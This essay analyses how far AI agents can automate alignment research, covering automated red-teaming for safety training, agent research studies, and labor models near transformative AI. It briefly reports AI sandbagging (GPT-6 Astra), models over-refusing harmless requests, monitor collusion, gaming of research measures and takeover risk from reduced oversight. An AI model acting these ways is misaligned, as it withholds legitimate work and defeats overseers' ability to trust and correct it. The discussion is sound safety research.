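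In *ReSI* (October 2026), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues built a system that trains a model to be safer over repeated rounds. In each round, automated attacks look for prompts that make the current model behave unsafely. The system tests different combinations of attack data and training method on a small scale, then runs full training with the most promising ones. Among the resulting versions that still follow instructions and don't refuse too many harmless requests, it keeps the one with the largest safety gain. That version becomes the target of the next round.

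Zheng and colleagues tested the results on four models with X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns of conversation and that the system had not used in training. The attack's average success rate fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. It succeeded 56.69% of the time against GPT-5.6-Luna, the most resistant of the leading models they tested.

An attack that still works almost one time in three is a serious weakness, but the improvement is large and extended to an unfamiliar kind of attack. The system automates less than its full name, "recursive safety improvement", suggests. People supplied the attacks and training methods that it chooses from, and the search procedure and tests stay the same in every round, so the system gets no better at alignment research as the target model gets safer.

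### Questions without a score

In all of these experiments, people had reduced the problem to a numerical score before the agents began. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, instead gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote the papers to grade the results. The agents couldn't look up the findings, and the graders had already spent months on the same questions. Only one of the papers, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and others, is close to alignment research. It is about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control those personas. The other is about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data.

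Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and rented chips for experiments. The agents surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical problem without help. The authors still rejected both papers, giving the personas paper a 2 and the tables paper a 1 on a scale where 6 is a strong accept.

The agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, then abandoned them after small, poorly designed tests. In the personas experiment, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. In the other experiment, the agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then argued that no approach of this kind could work, which the paper's author called a huge leap from a few failures.

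The two agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human graders later raised. The agents' own reviewing program never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found much the same problems, but this agent had the opposite budget problem. It spent all $3,000 in just over two days, before it had properly tested its best idea.

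The personas agent did produce one result that might interest alignment researchers. Training a model on harmful answers to a narrow set of questions can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results to make their papers look better. The agents usually began with exciting claims and withdrew them when the evidence contradicted them.

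Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew they were reading AI-written work, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Blind reviewers might have given somewhat higher scores, but bias can't explain why the agents broke the page limit or left half their budget unspent. The result could soon be out of date, and the team plans to repeat the test with newer models.

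### Decisions that people still made

Across these studies, AI agents did useful work reading the literature, proposing methods for a fixed goal, writing code and running experiments. People made most of the decisions before and after that work.

Chen and colleagues chose the tests themselves, inspecting about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each before including it in their study. To see how much this choice mattered, they had agents try to improve results on a single prompt injection test. The best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect result on that test but only 2% on another, and it made the model worse on a third. Some methods that did well on a single jailbreak test had taught the model to refuse almost everything, and in the worst case it complied with only 6% of harmless requests. The researchers found it hard to predict which tests would lead to improvements that carry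 over to others.

People also had to judge whether the results apply to stronger systems. Most of the models the agents trained were small, and even the largest open one, with 72 billion parameters, showed failures that existing tools can detect. In more capable systems, some failures may appear only during work that lasts for days. If each trial took a week instead of half an hour, 150 consecutive trials would take almost three years. Agents would then have to guess which experiments were worth running, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were bad at that.

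The evidence on how well agents set research direction is mixed. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs in which agents started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which they chose their own, and found similar results. But the agents chose only the training method, since people had already fixed the goal and the tests. The agents also tended to make the same choice. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same basic approach, which followed a well-known earlier paper. When the researchers accepted only ideas that an AI judge rated as surprising, the winning method did much better in the audit on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. No agent in any of the experiments was asked which alignment problem was most worth solving.

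*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, November 2026) proposes a large benchmark covering many kinds of safety research. Nobody has built it yet, and existing benchmarks such as AuditBench and SAEScientist-Bench cover only parts of this work. frmsaul hopes it would help researchers decide which tasks to give to which models and lead laboratories to compete over safety research as they do over capabilities. It might also help catch a model that underperforms on purpose, as OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra doing, though a low score could equally mean that the model is bad at the task.

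Every task in such a benchmark would need a numerical result that anyone can check. People would still have to decide which results are worth improving and judge whether a technique will keep working on smarter models. frmsaul accepts this, and argues that automating the measurable tasks would give human researchers more time for those decisions.

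## How much research a year near transformative AI could contain

AI agents can already do some alignment research, at least when people choose the question and the test. How much research anyone can do before AI becomes dangerous depends on two dates. On the automation date, A, AI systems become able to do alignment research. On the danger date, D, they become too dangerous to use. Human researchers work from today until D, while AI systems contribute only between A and D. The total amount of research is

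R = (H summed from today to D) + (L summed from A to D),

where H is the number of human researchers and L is AI labor, counted in human researchers who would do the same work. If both stay constant, and A and D are in years from today, the total is

R = H × D + L × (D − A).

Suppose A is ten years away and D comes six months later. Over those ten and a half years, 600 human researchers do 6,300 researcher-years of research. In the last six months, AI labor equal to 600,000 researchers does another 300,000. About 98% of the research would then happen in those six months.

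### Early and late delay

An early delay, before AI systems can do alignment research, postpones A and D by the same amount. The gap between the two dates stays at six months, so a year of early delay adds only a year of human labor, or 600 researcher-years. A late delay happens after A and postpones only D. A year of late delay adds 600,600 researcher-years, because the humans and the AI systems both keep working. By this count, nine hours of late delay add as much research as a year of early delay.

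In practice, A is not a single day. AI labor has already begun to rise and will probably keep rising until D, so the last month before D would contain more research than the first month after A.

An early delay may also add more than 600 researcher-years, because factories keep making chips. Suppose AI software takes a year longer to develop and the world's stock of AI chips doubles in that year. When A arrives, developers can run twice as many copies. If the gap between A and D still lasts six months, the AI systems do 600,000 researcher-years of work instead of 300,000. The extra chips would then add 500 times as much research as the extra year of human labor. But they could also speed up capabilities research, and if that shortened the gap to three months, the gain would disappear. A delay caused by a limit on chip production would not have this effect.

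Developers would probably find a use for the extra chips. Epoch AI said in May 2026 that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it (*Our latest work*).

Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI until 2021, gave a different reason for valuing time near transformative AI more than earlier time. In 2023, he defended his earlier work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Critics said that RLHF had brought dangerous systems closer by making AI more useful and profitable. Christiano replied that slowing AI down by avoiding RLHF would have achieved little. He expected the great majority of effective safety work to come when researchers had systems much closer to posing a risk, because they could then watch those systems deceive people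 or cheat at their tasks. This argument would apply even if humans did all the research.

He also thought some of the time gained by slowing down early would be lost later, because people who underestimate AI for longer will invest more suddenly once they notice what it can do. He preferred that the training run for transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because spending that starts lower can grow faster.

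Christiano guessed that his own work had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought it forward by one to four weeks. One commenter, who attributed the release largely to RLHF, thought the release alone had brought it forward by 8 to 16 weeks. If those weeks were lost early, before AI systems could do much of the research, even 16 weeks is a small loss compared with the research those systems might do later. But the commenter worried more that ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race and made regulation harder. That would be a much greater loss, because a race could shorten the later period, when AI systems could do much more research.

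### Finnveden's calculation

Lukas Finnveden, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimated in 2023 how much research a month of late delay could contain. He imagined a cautious developer that is ahead of its competitors and keeps improving its AI until the next improvement would carry a significant risk of an AI takeover. It then stops capabilities research and puts all its effort into alignment until the competitors catch up. Each month of any lead it still has at that point becomes a month of late delay.

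His estimate counts tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. It uses four numbers:

- The developer can generate about 20 million tokens a second on the chips that trained its model.
- A hundred tokens do as much for alignment as one second of a human researcher's work.
- Those hundred tokens come from ten streams working in parallel, with ten tokens from each.
- Each stream produces 50 tokens a second.

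The figure of 20 million comes from a companion post, *Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized*. The post describes a developer that trains a model for a year on a quarter of the AI computing power that existed in early 2023. By the standard rules of that time, this is enough to train a model with 11 trillion parameters on 220 trillion tokens, or about 20 tokens per parameter. The developer would therefore train on about seven million tokens a second. Generating a token takes about a third as much computing as training on one, so the same chips could generate about 21 million tokens a second, compared with the post's figure of 23 million.

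A developer with enough chips to train a model therefore has enough to run a huge number of copies. The number grows with the size of the training run, because larger models are also trained on more data, so the computing needed for training grows faster than the computing needed to run each copy. Finnveden calculated that the chips for a training run that used a thousand times as much computing, and took four months instead of twelve, could run about a hundred times as many copies.

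From these inputs, he concluded that each month of lead would be worth 15,000 human researchers working for 15 months. That is 225,000 researcher-months, but his inputs actually give about 600,000:

1. A stream produces 50 tokens a second, and ten of them are its share of one second of human research. A group of ten streams therefore does five seconds of research every second.
2. The group runs 24 hours a day, and Finnveden assumes that a human works eight. Each day, it does 5 × 3 = 15 times as much as one human.
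3. The group uses 500 tokens a second, so 20 million tokens a second can supply 40,000 groups.
4. In a month, the 40,000 groups do 40,000 × 15 = 600,000 researcher-months of work.

The figure in Finnveden's footnote is lower because the calculation includes the 24-hour day in only one of two places. It starts from 23 million tokens a second, enough for 230,000 seconds of research every second, and divides the 230,000 by 15 to find the number of parallel researchers. The 15 includes a factor of three for working around the clock, but the 230,000 doesn't. Dividing by five instead gives 46,000 researchers, or 40,000 if the input is 20 million tokens a second.

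A direct count confirms the correction. At 200,000 seconds of research every second, the chips do about 518 billion seconds of research in a 30-day month. A human who works eight hours on each of those days does 864,000 seconds, so the chips do about 600,000 researcher-months of work. Even this is somewhat low, because most people take weekends off. With a working year of 2,000 hours, the figure is about 864,000 researcher-months.

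### The number of tokens in a second of research

The correction triples the estimate, but one of the inputs is uncertain by much more than that. Finnveden wrote that he had more or less made up the figure of 100 tokens for a second of research. If the true figure were 1,000, a month would contain 60,000 researcher-months instead of 600,000, and if it were ten, a month would contain six million.

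*Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized* gives a reason to expect that AI systems will at first need many tokens to match a second of human research. With so many tokens available, they could do more research than all human AI researchers together while each token was still worth much less than a second of human thought. Suppose 30,000 people work on capabilities for eight hours a day. Averaged over the full day, they do 10,000 seconds of research every second. AI systems generating 23 million tokens a second would match them if each second of research took 2,300 tokens. AI labor would then equal 30,000 researchers, and would reach 600,000 only after tokens had become about twenty times as productive.

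Evidence from software work also suggests more than 100 tokens per second of human work. In December 2024, the leading system on a standard test of fixing real software bugs used around eight million tokens per problem. If an engineer would need an hour for each problem, that is about 2,200 tokens per second of the engineer's time. Some of those tokens may be text the system read, which takes it much less time than writing. The system is nearly two years old, and later ones may need fewer tokens for the same work.

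Anthropic has since reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026 (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Reuters). If each agent were a single stream producing 50 tokens a second, they would equal 45,000 human researchers under Finnveden's conversion. Few of them would be alignment researchers, since safety work received only about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July.

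METR found that the company's pace of development had doubled in a year, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is far less than one would expect from 45,000 extra researchers. The agents may spend much of their time waiting for programs to run, their tokens may be worth less than Finnveden supposed, or the work may depend on things that more labor can't supply. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed.

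The agent count does show that tens of thousands of AI workers can now run at once. At $22 per agent-hour, the rate in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, running 40,000 agents nonstop would cost about $630 million a month, which is high but not prohibitive.

### From labor to progress

If AI labor is a thousand times the size of the human field, a month near transformative AI nominally contains as much research as 1,000 early months. This assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles what they find out.

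Adding researchers usually brings diminishing returns because they duplicate each other's work, wait for each other's results, and move on to weaker ideas after trying the best ones. Copies of one AI system may be worse than people in this respect, as Anthropic's agents were when nearly all of them took the same approach to sycophancy.

Suppose instead that output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, so that four times as many people do twice as much. Speed still counts in full, because a researcher who works 15 times as fast finishes every step in a fifteenth of the time. A late month is then worth

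15 × √(40,000 / 600) ≈ 122

early months, or about ten years. If the same labor came from 600,000 AI researchers working at human speed, a late month would be worth only √(600,000 / 600), or about 32 early months. Under diminishing returns, fast researchers are worth more than many slow ones.

Both 1,000 and 122 are illustrations. Nobody has measured how progress in alignment depends on the number of researchers, and the square root is only a convenient example of diminishing returns.

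The value of a late month also depends on how an AI system spends its tokens. If a second of research takes 1,000 tokens, the extra tokens could come from more streams working in parallel or from each stream thinking for longer. Longer thinking removes most of the speed advantage. The table shows how many early months a late month is worth in each case.

| Tokens for one second of research | Parallel researchers | Speed | Early months, if all labor counts fully | Early months, with the square root |
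|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, from 10 streams | 40,000 | 15 times human | 1,000 | 122 |
| 1,000, from 100 streams | 4,000 | 15 times human | 100 | 39 |
| 1,000, from 10 streams | 40,000 | 1.5 times human | 100 | 12 |

The last row may be the most realistic for systems that reason at length before they answer. In a comment on *Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized*, a reader noted that newer models had become more capable by using more computation on each problem, and not only by doing more work in parallel. In the last row, a late month would still be worth a year of early research, but not decades.

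### Research that must happen in sequence

Some research may gain nothing from extra people. In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of alignment, gave a simple model of this. He supposed that aligning a very capable AI system takes 1,000 person-years of research, divided as follows:

- **Parallel work.** People can do 900 of the person-years in separate pieces that take five years each. It would take 180 people five years, or more realistically 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.
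- **Sequential work.** The other 100 person-years form four sequences of 25 years each. Every step in a sequence depends on the one before, so nobody can finish a sequence in less than 25 years.

Four people could work on the four sequences at the same time. A field of 600 competent researchers could finish the parallel work in five years but would then wait another 20 for the sequences, and a field of 60,000 would finish no sooner.

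If transformative AI is 26 years away, the field finishes its 25-year sequences of work with a year to spare. A piece of research that completed all 900 person-years of parallel work but brought transformative AI forward by two years would leave only 24 years for those sequences, and the field would fail. No number of new researchers would make up for the missing year, so the exchange rate between researchers and time is infinite.

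Soares used the model to argue against people who justify capabilities research by saying that it helps alignment more than it helps capabilities. He didn't claim that the model's numbers were right, but he expected sequential time to be a key resource. He thought that studying how existing AI systems behave is fairly easy to divide among many people, but that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals is not. He compared this conceptual work to developing general relativity, which he thought probably required years of one person's concentrated thought. He also thought that fields often advance when a new generation learns a slightly wrong framework well enough to see past it. He argued that if alignment needs three such rounds, even a large, well-funded field couldn't complete them in five years.

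One commenter objected that Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually sequential, whereas engineering speeds up greatly in wartime when governments put more people on it. Another replied that more engineers help once people know what to build, and that alignment researchers don't yet know how to solve their problem even in principle. Who is right depends on how alignment gets solved. The sequences of work may be short if it takes many modest improvements to existing methods, like those the agents found in Anthropic's experiments, and long if it takes a new theory.

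Faster researchers can shorten work that has to be done in sequence, which adding more researchers can't do. At 15 times human speed, 25 years of sequential work takes 20 months. A developer that could hold AI at a safe level for two years might therefore finish research that would take humans a generation.

If AI systems do sequential research 15 times as fast as humans, each year that humans spend on it before A saves the AI systems about 24 days. A year of early delay is therefore worth about 24 days of late delay, compared with nine hours when all labor counts equally. Early theoretical research thus keeps much more of its value than a count of researcher-years suggests, provided that AI systems can build on it.

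It is less clear that AI systems could go through Soares's generations at 15 times human speed. A model learns its framework from its training data, so a thousand copies may all share the same wrong ideas. If each change of framework required a newly trained model, the length of training runs would limit how quickly frameworks could change, however fast the models think. *Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized* cites an estimate that training runs will probably last less than 14 or 15 months, because a longer run would lose out to one that started later with better chips and methods. Three runs near that limit would take about three and a half years.

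### What would not speed up

The speed of the chips limits how quickly large training runs and many experiments can finish. Half-hour trials on small models, like those in Anthropic's experiments, avoid most of this wait, but research on the most capable systems may require training one or watching it work for weeks. Faster researchers can design these experiments better and run fewer of them, but they still have to wait for the results.

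Even a small amount of waiting takes away most of the gain from speed. If a share f of a 25-year sequence stays at its normal pace and AI systems do the rest 15 times as fast, the sequence takes

25 × (f + (1 − f) / 15) years.

| Share of the sequence that stays at normal speed | Time for the whole sequence |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7 years (20 months) |
| 5% | 2.8 years |
| 10% | 4 years |
| 20% | 6.3 years |
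| 50% | 13.3 years |

Computer scientists call this effect Amdahl's law. The part of a program that can't run faster soon limits the speed of the whole program. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives the code-review bottleneck at Anthropic as an example.

Human review would limit alignment research in the same way. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* describes a hypothetical AI system whose papers would each take a human 100 hours to write and one hour to read and evaluate. However fast the system writes, the field can then move at most 100 times as fast as before. If all 600 human researchers only reviewed papers, they could evaluate the work of 60,000 researchers, a tenth of what 600,000 would produce. A late month would then be nominally worth 100 early months instead of 1,000.

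A much greater speed-up would require people to check almost nothing. The same post calculates that fitting a thousand years of research into one week would require automating about 99.998% of the work. People already see little of what Anthropic's own agents do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an automated system flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automated checks, and that people review about 50 of them. Looking for misbehavior takes less human attention than judging research, because most transcripts are presumably harmless, while an unchecked research result may be wrong even if the agent did nothing suspicious.

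Estimates for capabilities research also suggest that much of the work doesn't speed up when researchers do. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written in April 2026 about Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, Redwood Research guesses that AI progress as a whole would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. By its reading, a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies they would need to work around eight times as fast. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research takes this to mean about 40 times, which it considers far too high.

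If these relationships hold at higher speeds, researchers who worked 15 times as fast would make progress only about 1.7 to 3.2 times as fast. A 25-year sequence would then take 8 to 15 years instead of 20 months. That is probably too pessimistic for alignment theory, which needs less computing power than building a leading AI system. It may be about right for alignment research that requires training such systems repeatedly.

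People may also have to keep choosing the research questions. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that technical work is no longer the main limit on alignment research, and that the harder part is turning a vague worry into a precise question and deciding whether the question captures what mattered about the worry. In March 2026, Africa thought AI systems were unlikely to be able to replace human judgment on this within 18 months. If he is right, AI systems could produce an enormous number of answers in a month close to transformative AI, but research would still have to wait for people to work out what to ask.

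## What a human researcher is worth once AI systems do research

One more human researcher could add far more than their own hours of work if research has to wait for people to choose the questions, but adds little if AI systems can do everything a person does. A short forum post, *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, describes these two possibilities. In the additive model, human and AI research are added together, and alignment gets solved if the total is large enough. In the multiplicative model, people manage AI systems much as a professor manages graduate students, so output depends on how well people can direct and judge the work.

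### Adding and multiplying

In the additive model, H human researchers and AI labor equal to L researchers produce H + L researcher-years of work in a year. With 600 humans and AI labor equal to 600,000 researchers, the total is 600,600 researcher-years, and one more human raises output by one part in 600,600. If the period near transformative AI lasts a year, a second year like it would add as much research as 600,600 more people working during the first.

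In the multiplicative model, output is H × s, where H is the number of human researchers and s is how many times as much each one gets done with AI. With 600 researchers, an s of 1,001 gives the same total of 600,600 researcher-years. But one more researcher now adds 1,001 researcher-years, or 1/600 of the total, so a second year is worth only 600 added researchers. This exchange rate would be the same if s were ten or a million, because s multiplies the work of the extra person and the extra year alike.

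The models disagree most about people who start today. Suppose again that AI systems become able to do alignment research in ten years and too dangerous to use six months later. Someone who works for the whole period adds 10.5 researcher-years in the additive model. In the multiplicative model, they add

10 + 0.5 × 1,001 = 510.5.

Almost all of this comes from the last six months. A person who spent the ten years studying and did no research until the AI systems arrived would still add about 500.

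A year of early delay adds 600 researcher-years of work at the human pace, which is little more than one extra person would contribute in the multiplicative model. It also gives the field time to train people. If the field grew by 21% from 600 researchers in that year, the 126 newcomers would add about 63,000 researcher-years during the last six months in the multiplicative model, compared with 63 in the additive model.

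The multiplicative model assumes that each additional person can put another thousand AI researchers to work. That is realistic only if there is more AI labor than people can direct. If each of the 600 people can direct 100 AI researchers, 540,000 of the 600,000 AI researchers are idle, and a 601st person could put 100 of them to work. If each person can direct 10,000, 60 people are enough to direct them all, and the field is short of chips.

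For problems with good tests, the evidence favors the additive model, since the agents that Chen and colleagues ran did about as well with their own ideas as with experienced researchers' ideas. For questions without a test, however, one reader of the forum post reported getting useful answers from language models only on subjects they almost understood already, because the models usually gave several convincing wrong answers before a right one. The reader thought that AI multiplies a person's competence, which can be negative. Someone who can't recognize the wrong answers may therefore do worse with AI than without it.

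### Partial substitutes

AI systems will probably replace people in some parts of research and depend on them in others. Economists often describe such cases with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [a × H^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research output, a is the weight on human labor, and ρ, which is at most 1, determines how easily one kind of labor can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is 2, a 1% fall in the price of AI labor relative to human labor leads a developer to use about 2% more AI labor per human.

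When ρ is 1, the formula is a weighted sum, as in the additive model. When ρ is below zero, no amount of AI labor can make up for a shortage of people. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) uses a ρ of −1 (σ = 0.5) as its example of strong dependence on human skill and a ρ of 0.8 (σ = 5) as its example of easy replacement.

The table applies the formula to 600 human researchers, with equal weights on human and AI labor. The last column is based on the assumptions that the late period lasts a year and that every added researcher would contribute as much as the first.

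| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in output when AI labor grows from 600 to 600,000 | Added researchers worth one more late year |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (ρ = 1) | 500 times | 600,600 |
| 2 (ρ = 0.5) | 266 times | 19,600 |
| 1 (ρ = 0) | 32 times | 1,200 |
| 0.5 (ρ = −1) | 2 times | 601 |

In the last row, a thousand times as much AI labor only doubles output, and one more human researcher is worth almost as much as in the multiplicative model. The exchange rate varies by a factor of a thousand depending on a number that is very hard to estimate.

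In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate a related elasticity, between research labor and computing power at AI companies. One version of their model gave 2.58, which means that either can largely replace the other. Another version, which measures computing power by how many near-frontier experiments it could run, gave −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that neither can replace the other at all. The elasticity between people and AI systems in alignment research is at least as uncertain.

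The evidence on how tasks within a research project combine is somewhat better. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) cites a study he co-wrote earlier, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The value corresponding to ρ was about −1 in the median field. The study compared people rather than machines, but it suggests that doing some tasks extremely well seldom makes up for doing others slowly. AI might still take over any particular task completely, so much depends on how many tasks it can't take over.

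### When some of the work stays human

By Amdahl's law, if people must do 10% of the work at their usual speed and AI systems do the rest s times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/s).

When s is 1,000, this is 9.9, and it never exceeds ten. A late month is therefore worth at most ten early months, and a year of early delay is equivalent to about five weeks of late delay instead of nine hours.

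Ten times as much AI labor would raise the speed-up only from 9.91 to 9.99, while halving the human share to 5% would raise it to 19.6. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models these two kinds of improvement separately. Greater efficiency gets more AI research out of the same chips, and greater capability reduces the share of tasks only people can do. Once people are the bottleneck, efficiency gains speed up research very little. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly predicts that extra computing power for running AI systems will lose value in research when it grows much faster than human labor.

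Jones calculates a much higher limit because in his model people move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. If AI takes over 90% of the tasks, ten times as many people can work on each of the others. If those tasks then go ten times as fast, the limit rises from 10 to 100. Jones's figure is 225 because he also assumes that the machines researchers already use become infinitely productive. If AI takes over only a quarter of human tasks, his limit is four.

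How much adding people can speed up alignment research depends on whether they can divide the remaining work. Six hundred people can review 600 separate papers at once, but they can't as easily share the work of deciding what a test for scheming should measure.

AI systems could also reduce the amount of slow work by choosing experiments very well, as one participant notes in *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a discussion of the same limit in capabilities research. Similarly, an AI system that showed people only its ten most promising results would need less of their time than one that showed them a thousand.

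Developers could also check less, but Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy in 2024, warned in an interview with 80,000 Hours that this could give AI systems the power to take over.

### Which problems to hand over

Africa lists five properties that make a research task easy to automate: people can check the result easily, the task is well specified, feedback comes quickly, there are many examples to train on, and the task doesn't draw on many fields at once. Running a standard set of tests on a new model has all five, and in March 2026 Africa expected AI to do nearly all such work within 6 to 12 months. Few of these properties apply to defining deception precisely enough to be confident that a test measures it. He expected AI to make this kind of work perhaps twice as fast over the following 18 months. If the 10% of research that stays human is work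 of this kind, doubling its speed would raise the limit on the overall speed-up from ten times to twenty.

AI systems can do a huge amount of work on a problem that has no good measure of progress and produce results that only look like progress. Problems that people can split into short, separate tasks will benefit from AI labor sooner than ones with a single central obstacle. How directly a solution would help with aligning much more capable systems matters too, not only how easy the problem is. Laboratories will probably control most of the AI labor, so a problem that their leaders don't find convincing may get very little.

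Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the field according to what automation would require:

- **Empirical research** designs and runs experiments, given some idea of what to aim for.
- **Conceptual research** works out what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it.
- **Direct alignment work** makes particular AI systems more aligned, for instance by auditing their training data or monitoring them during training.

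He counts the design of tests as conceptual research, although the people who run experiments usually do it today and often find it the hardest part. He expects empirical research to be automated anyway, because that takes nearly the same abilities as automating capabilities research, so he sees little need to hurry it. If empirical research is automated first, good measures become more valuable because so many AI systems will be working to improve their results on them. A bad measure could lead 600,000 AI researchers to pursue the wrong goal, as happened on a small scale when Chen and colleagues gave their agents a single test for prompt injection.

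Conceptual research is harder to automate because it offers no reliable sign of progress. Cotton-Barratt suggests that people prepare training data for it, write software that helps existing models do better research, and build benchmarks of conceptual ability. He worries that better conceptual research could also contribute to dangerous technologies, but thinks automating it would probably do more good than harm.

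For direct alignment work, he imagines a system that already cares enough about being aligned to reflect on each change to itself and accept the ones that make it more aligned. This could make full use of the AI's abilities. But people would first have to be confident that the system started out honest with itself and wanting to be aligned, and gaining that confidence might be nearly as hard as aligning the system themselves.

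### Preparing before the systems arrive

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, argued in 2025 that safety researchers should already be preparing to automate their work. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, he distinguishes pipeline automation, in which AI systems carry out procedures that people have designed, from research automation, in which they increasingly come up with the ideas as well. Producing many tests for a known kind of bad behavior is an example of pipeline automation. He thought models at the time could run many safety pipelines but doubted that they could do research.

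Hobbhahn wants pipelines that improve on the day a new model arrives, as coding tools do when their makers switch to a better model. For a pipeline that uses a new model under monitoring, the developer would prepare several things in advance:

1. Tests of whether the model would make a trustworthy monitor, including whether it would collude with the systems it watches.
2. A way to detect deliberate underperformance on those tests.
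3. Tests for serious misalignment.
4. Automated procedures that the model can run, such as attacking other models to find their weaknesses.

When the model arrives, the developer runs the checks. If the model passes, the developer puts it to work on the procedures while a trusted model monitors it.

Saving a little time once AI systems do research can justify a lot of work now. If people must do 10% of the research, a field of 600 people with AI labor produces about 5,900 researcher-years of work a year, or 114 a week. Ten people who spent a year now on a pipeline that later saved the field one such week would contribute about eleven times as much as they would in a year of ordinary research.

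Hobbhahn also wants researchers to work on measures for judging AI research proposals and to write proposals of their own. People will have to choose among thousands of AI proposals with little time to understand each one, and the AI systems may be trying to game the measures, so researchers should study in advance how a model could cheat. He thinks that once AI makes experiments cheap to run, people in some fields should spend much of their time writing proposals for AI systems to carry out. This works better for research that many agents can do in parallel than for research in which each project depends on the last.

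Some preparations would take a long time even with AI help. Improving the physical security of chips can take months or years, as can changing how a company's staff work. A safety method that needs a large training run also needs managers to release computing power that others also want. Hobbhahn thinks the decisive period might last from three months to three years, and many of these preparations would barely fit into three months.

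People disagree about whether to prepare by learning more about a particular problem or by getting better at supervision. One commenter on the forum post about the two models favored supervision. They expected AI systems to stop needing an expert adviser quite soon, but expected the danger of using more powerful systems to keep limiting research. They argued that better supervision would let people use those systems at the same level of risk, and would help with every problem. The post's author replied that nobody has a scientific way to tell whether the risk is the same, and that finding one would take the kind of fundamental research the commenter wanted to put second. The commenter then proposed a looser standard, under which the risk counts as the same if the safety team is equally worried by both plans.

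That standard is usable, but it relies on the judgment of the safety team, so the team would still need people who understand the underlying problems. The commenter also recommended working now on problems that AI will be slow to help with, such as conceptual questions and policy, and on problems that a few years of work could get to the point where AI can speed them up.

### Unfinished research agendas

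Some lines of theory might take people decades to finish, as Soares expected of his sequential research. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that they can still be worth starting when transformative AI is close, because people can direct AI systems toward a line of research only as well as they understand it. Without a partly developed theory to ask for, they would have to rely more on the AI system's own judgment about what to study. The post applies this argument especially to theories of how agents make decisions, which have few uses today.

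One commenter objected that AI agents will take up an agenda only if a laboratory's leaders choose it, so its supporters should work on their credibility. Another replied that outside researchers could pursue the agenda themselves, because laboratories sell access to models close to their best. Outsiders might lose that access if laboratories kept their strongest models for their own use, and even with access, they might have too little computing power to compete.

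Another reader thought that a short time to transformative AI makes long-term research about ten times less useful. Theory takes time away from work on existing systems or policy, and a mistaken theory could lead AI researchers in the wrong direction. The factor of ten is a guess, but the concern about mistaken theories is serious, because people may not notice that a theory is wrong until they try to finish it. Much of the benefit probably comes early, when someone first states a problem clearly enough for others to work on. This favors starting several agendas over taking one as far as possible.

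### Work that AI may soon redo

Early technical work could also become obsolete quickly. Without AI, today's field of 600 researchers would need six days to redo one person's ten years of work. In the additive model, AI labor equal to 600,000 researchers would redo it in about nine minutes. If people must do 10% of the research, the whole field would need about 15 hours. So even when people remain essential, most of their earlier results lose much of their value. Researchers' skill keeps its value, as do results that save people time later.

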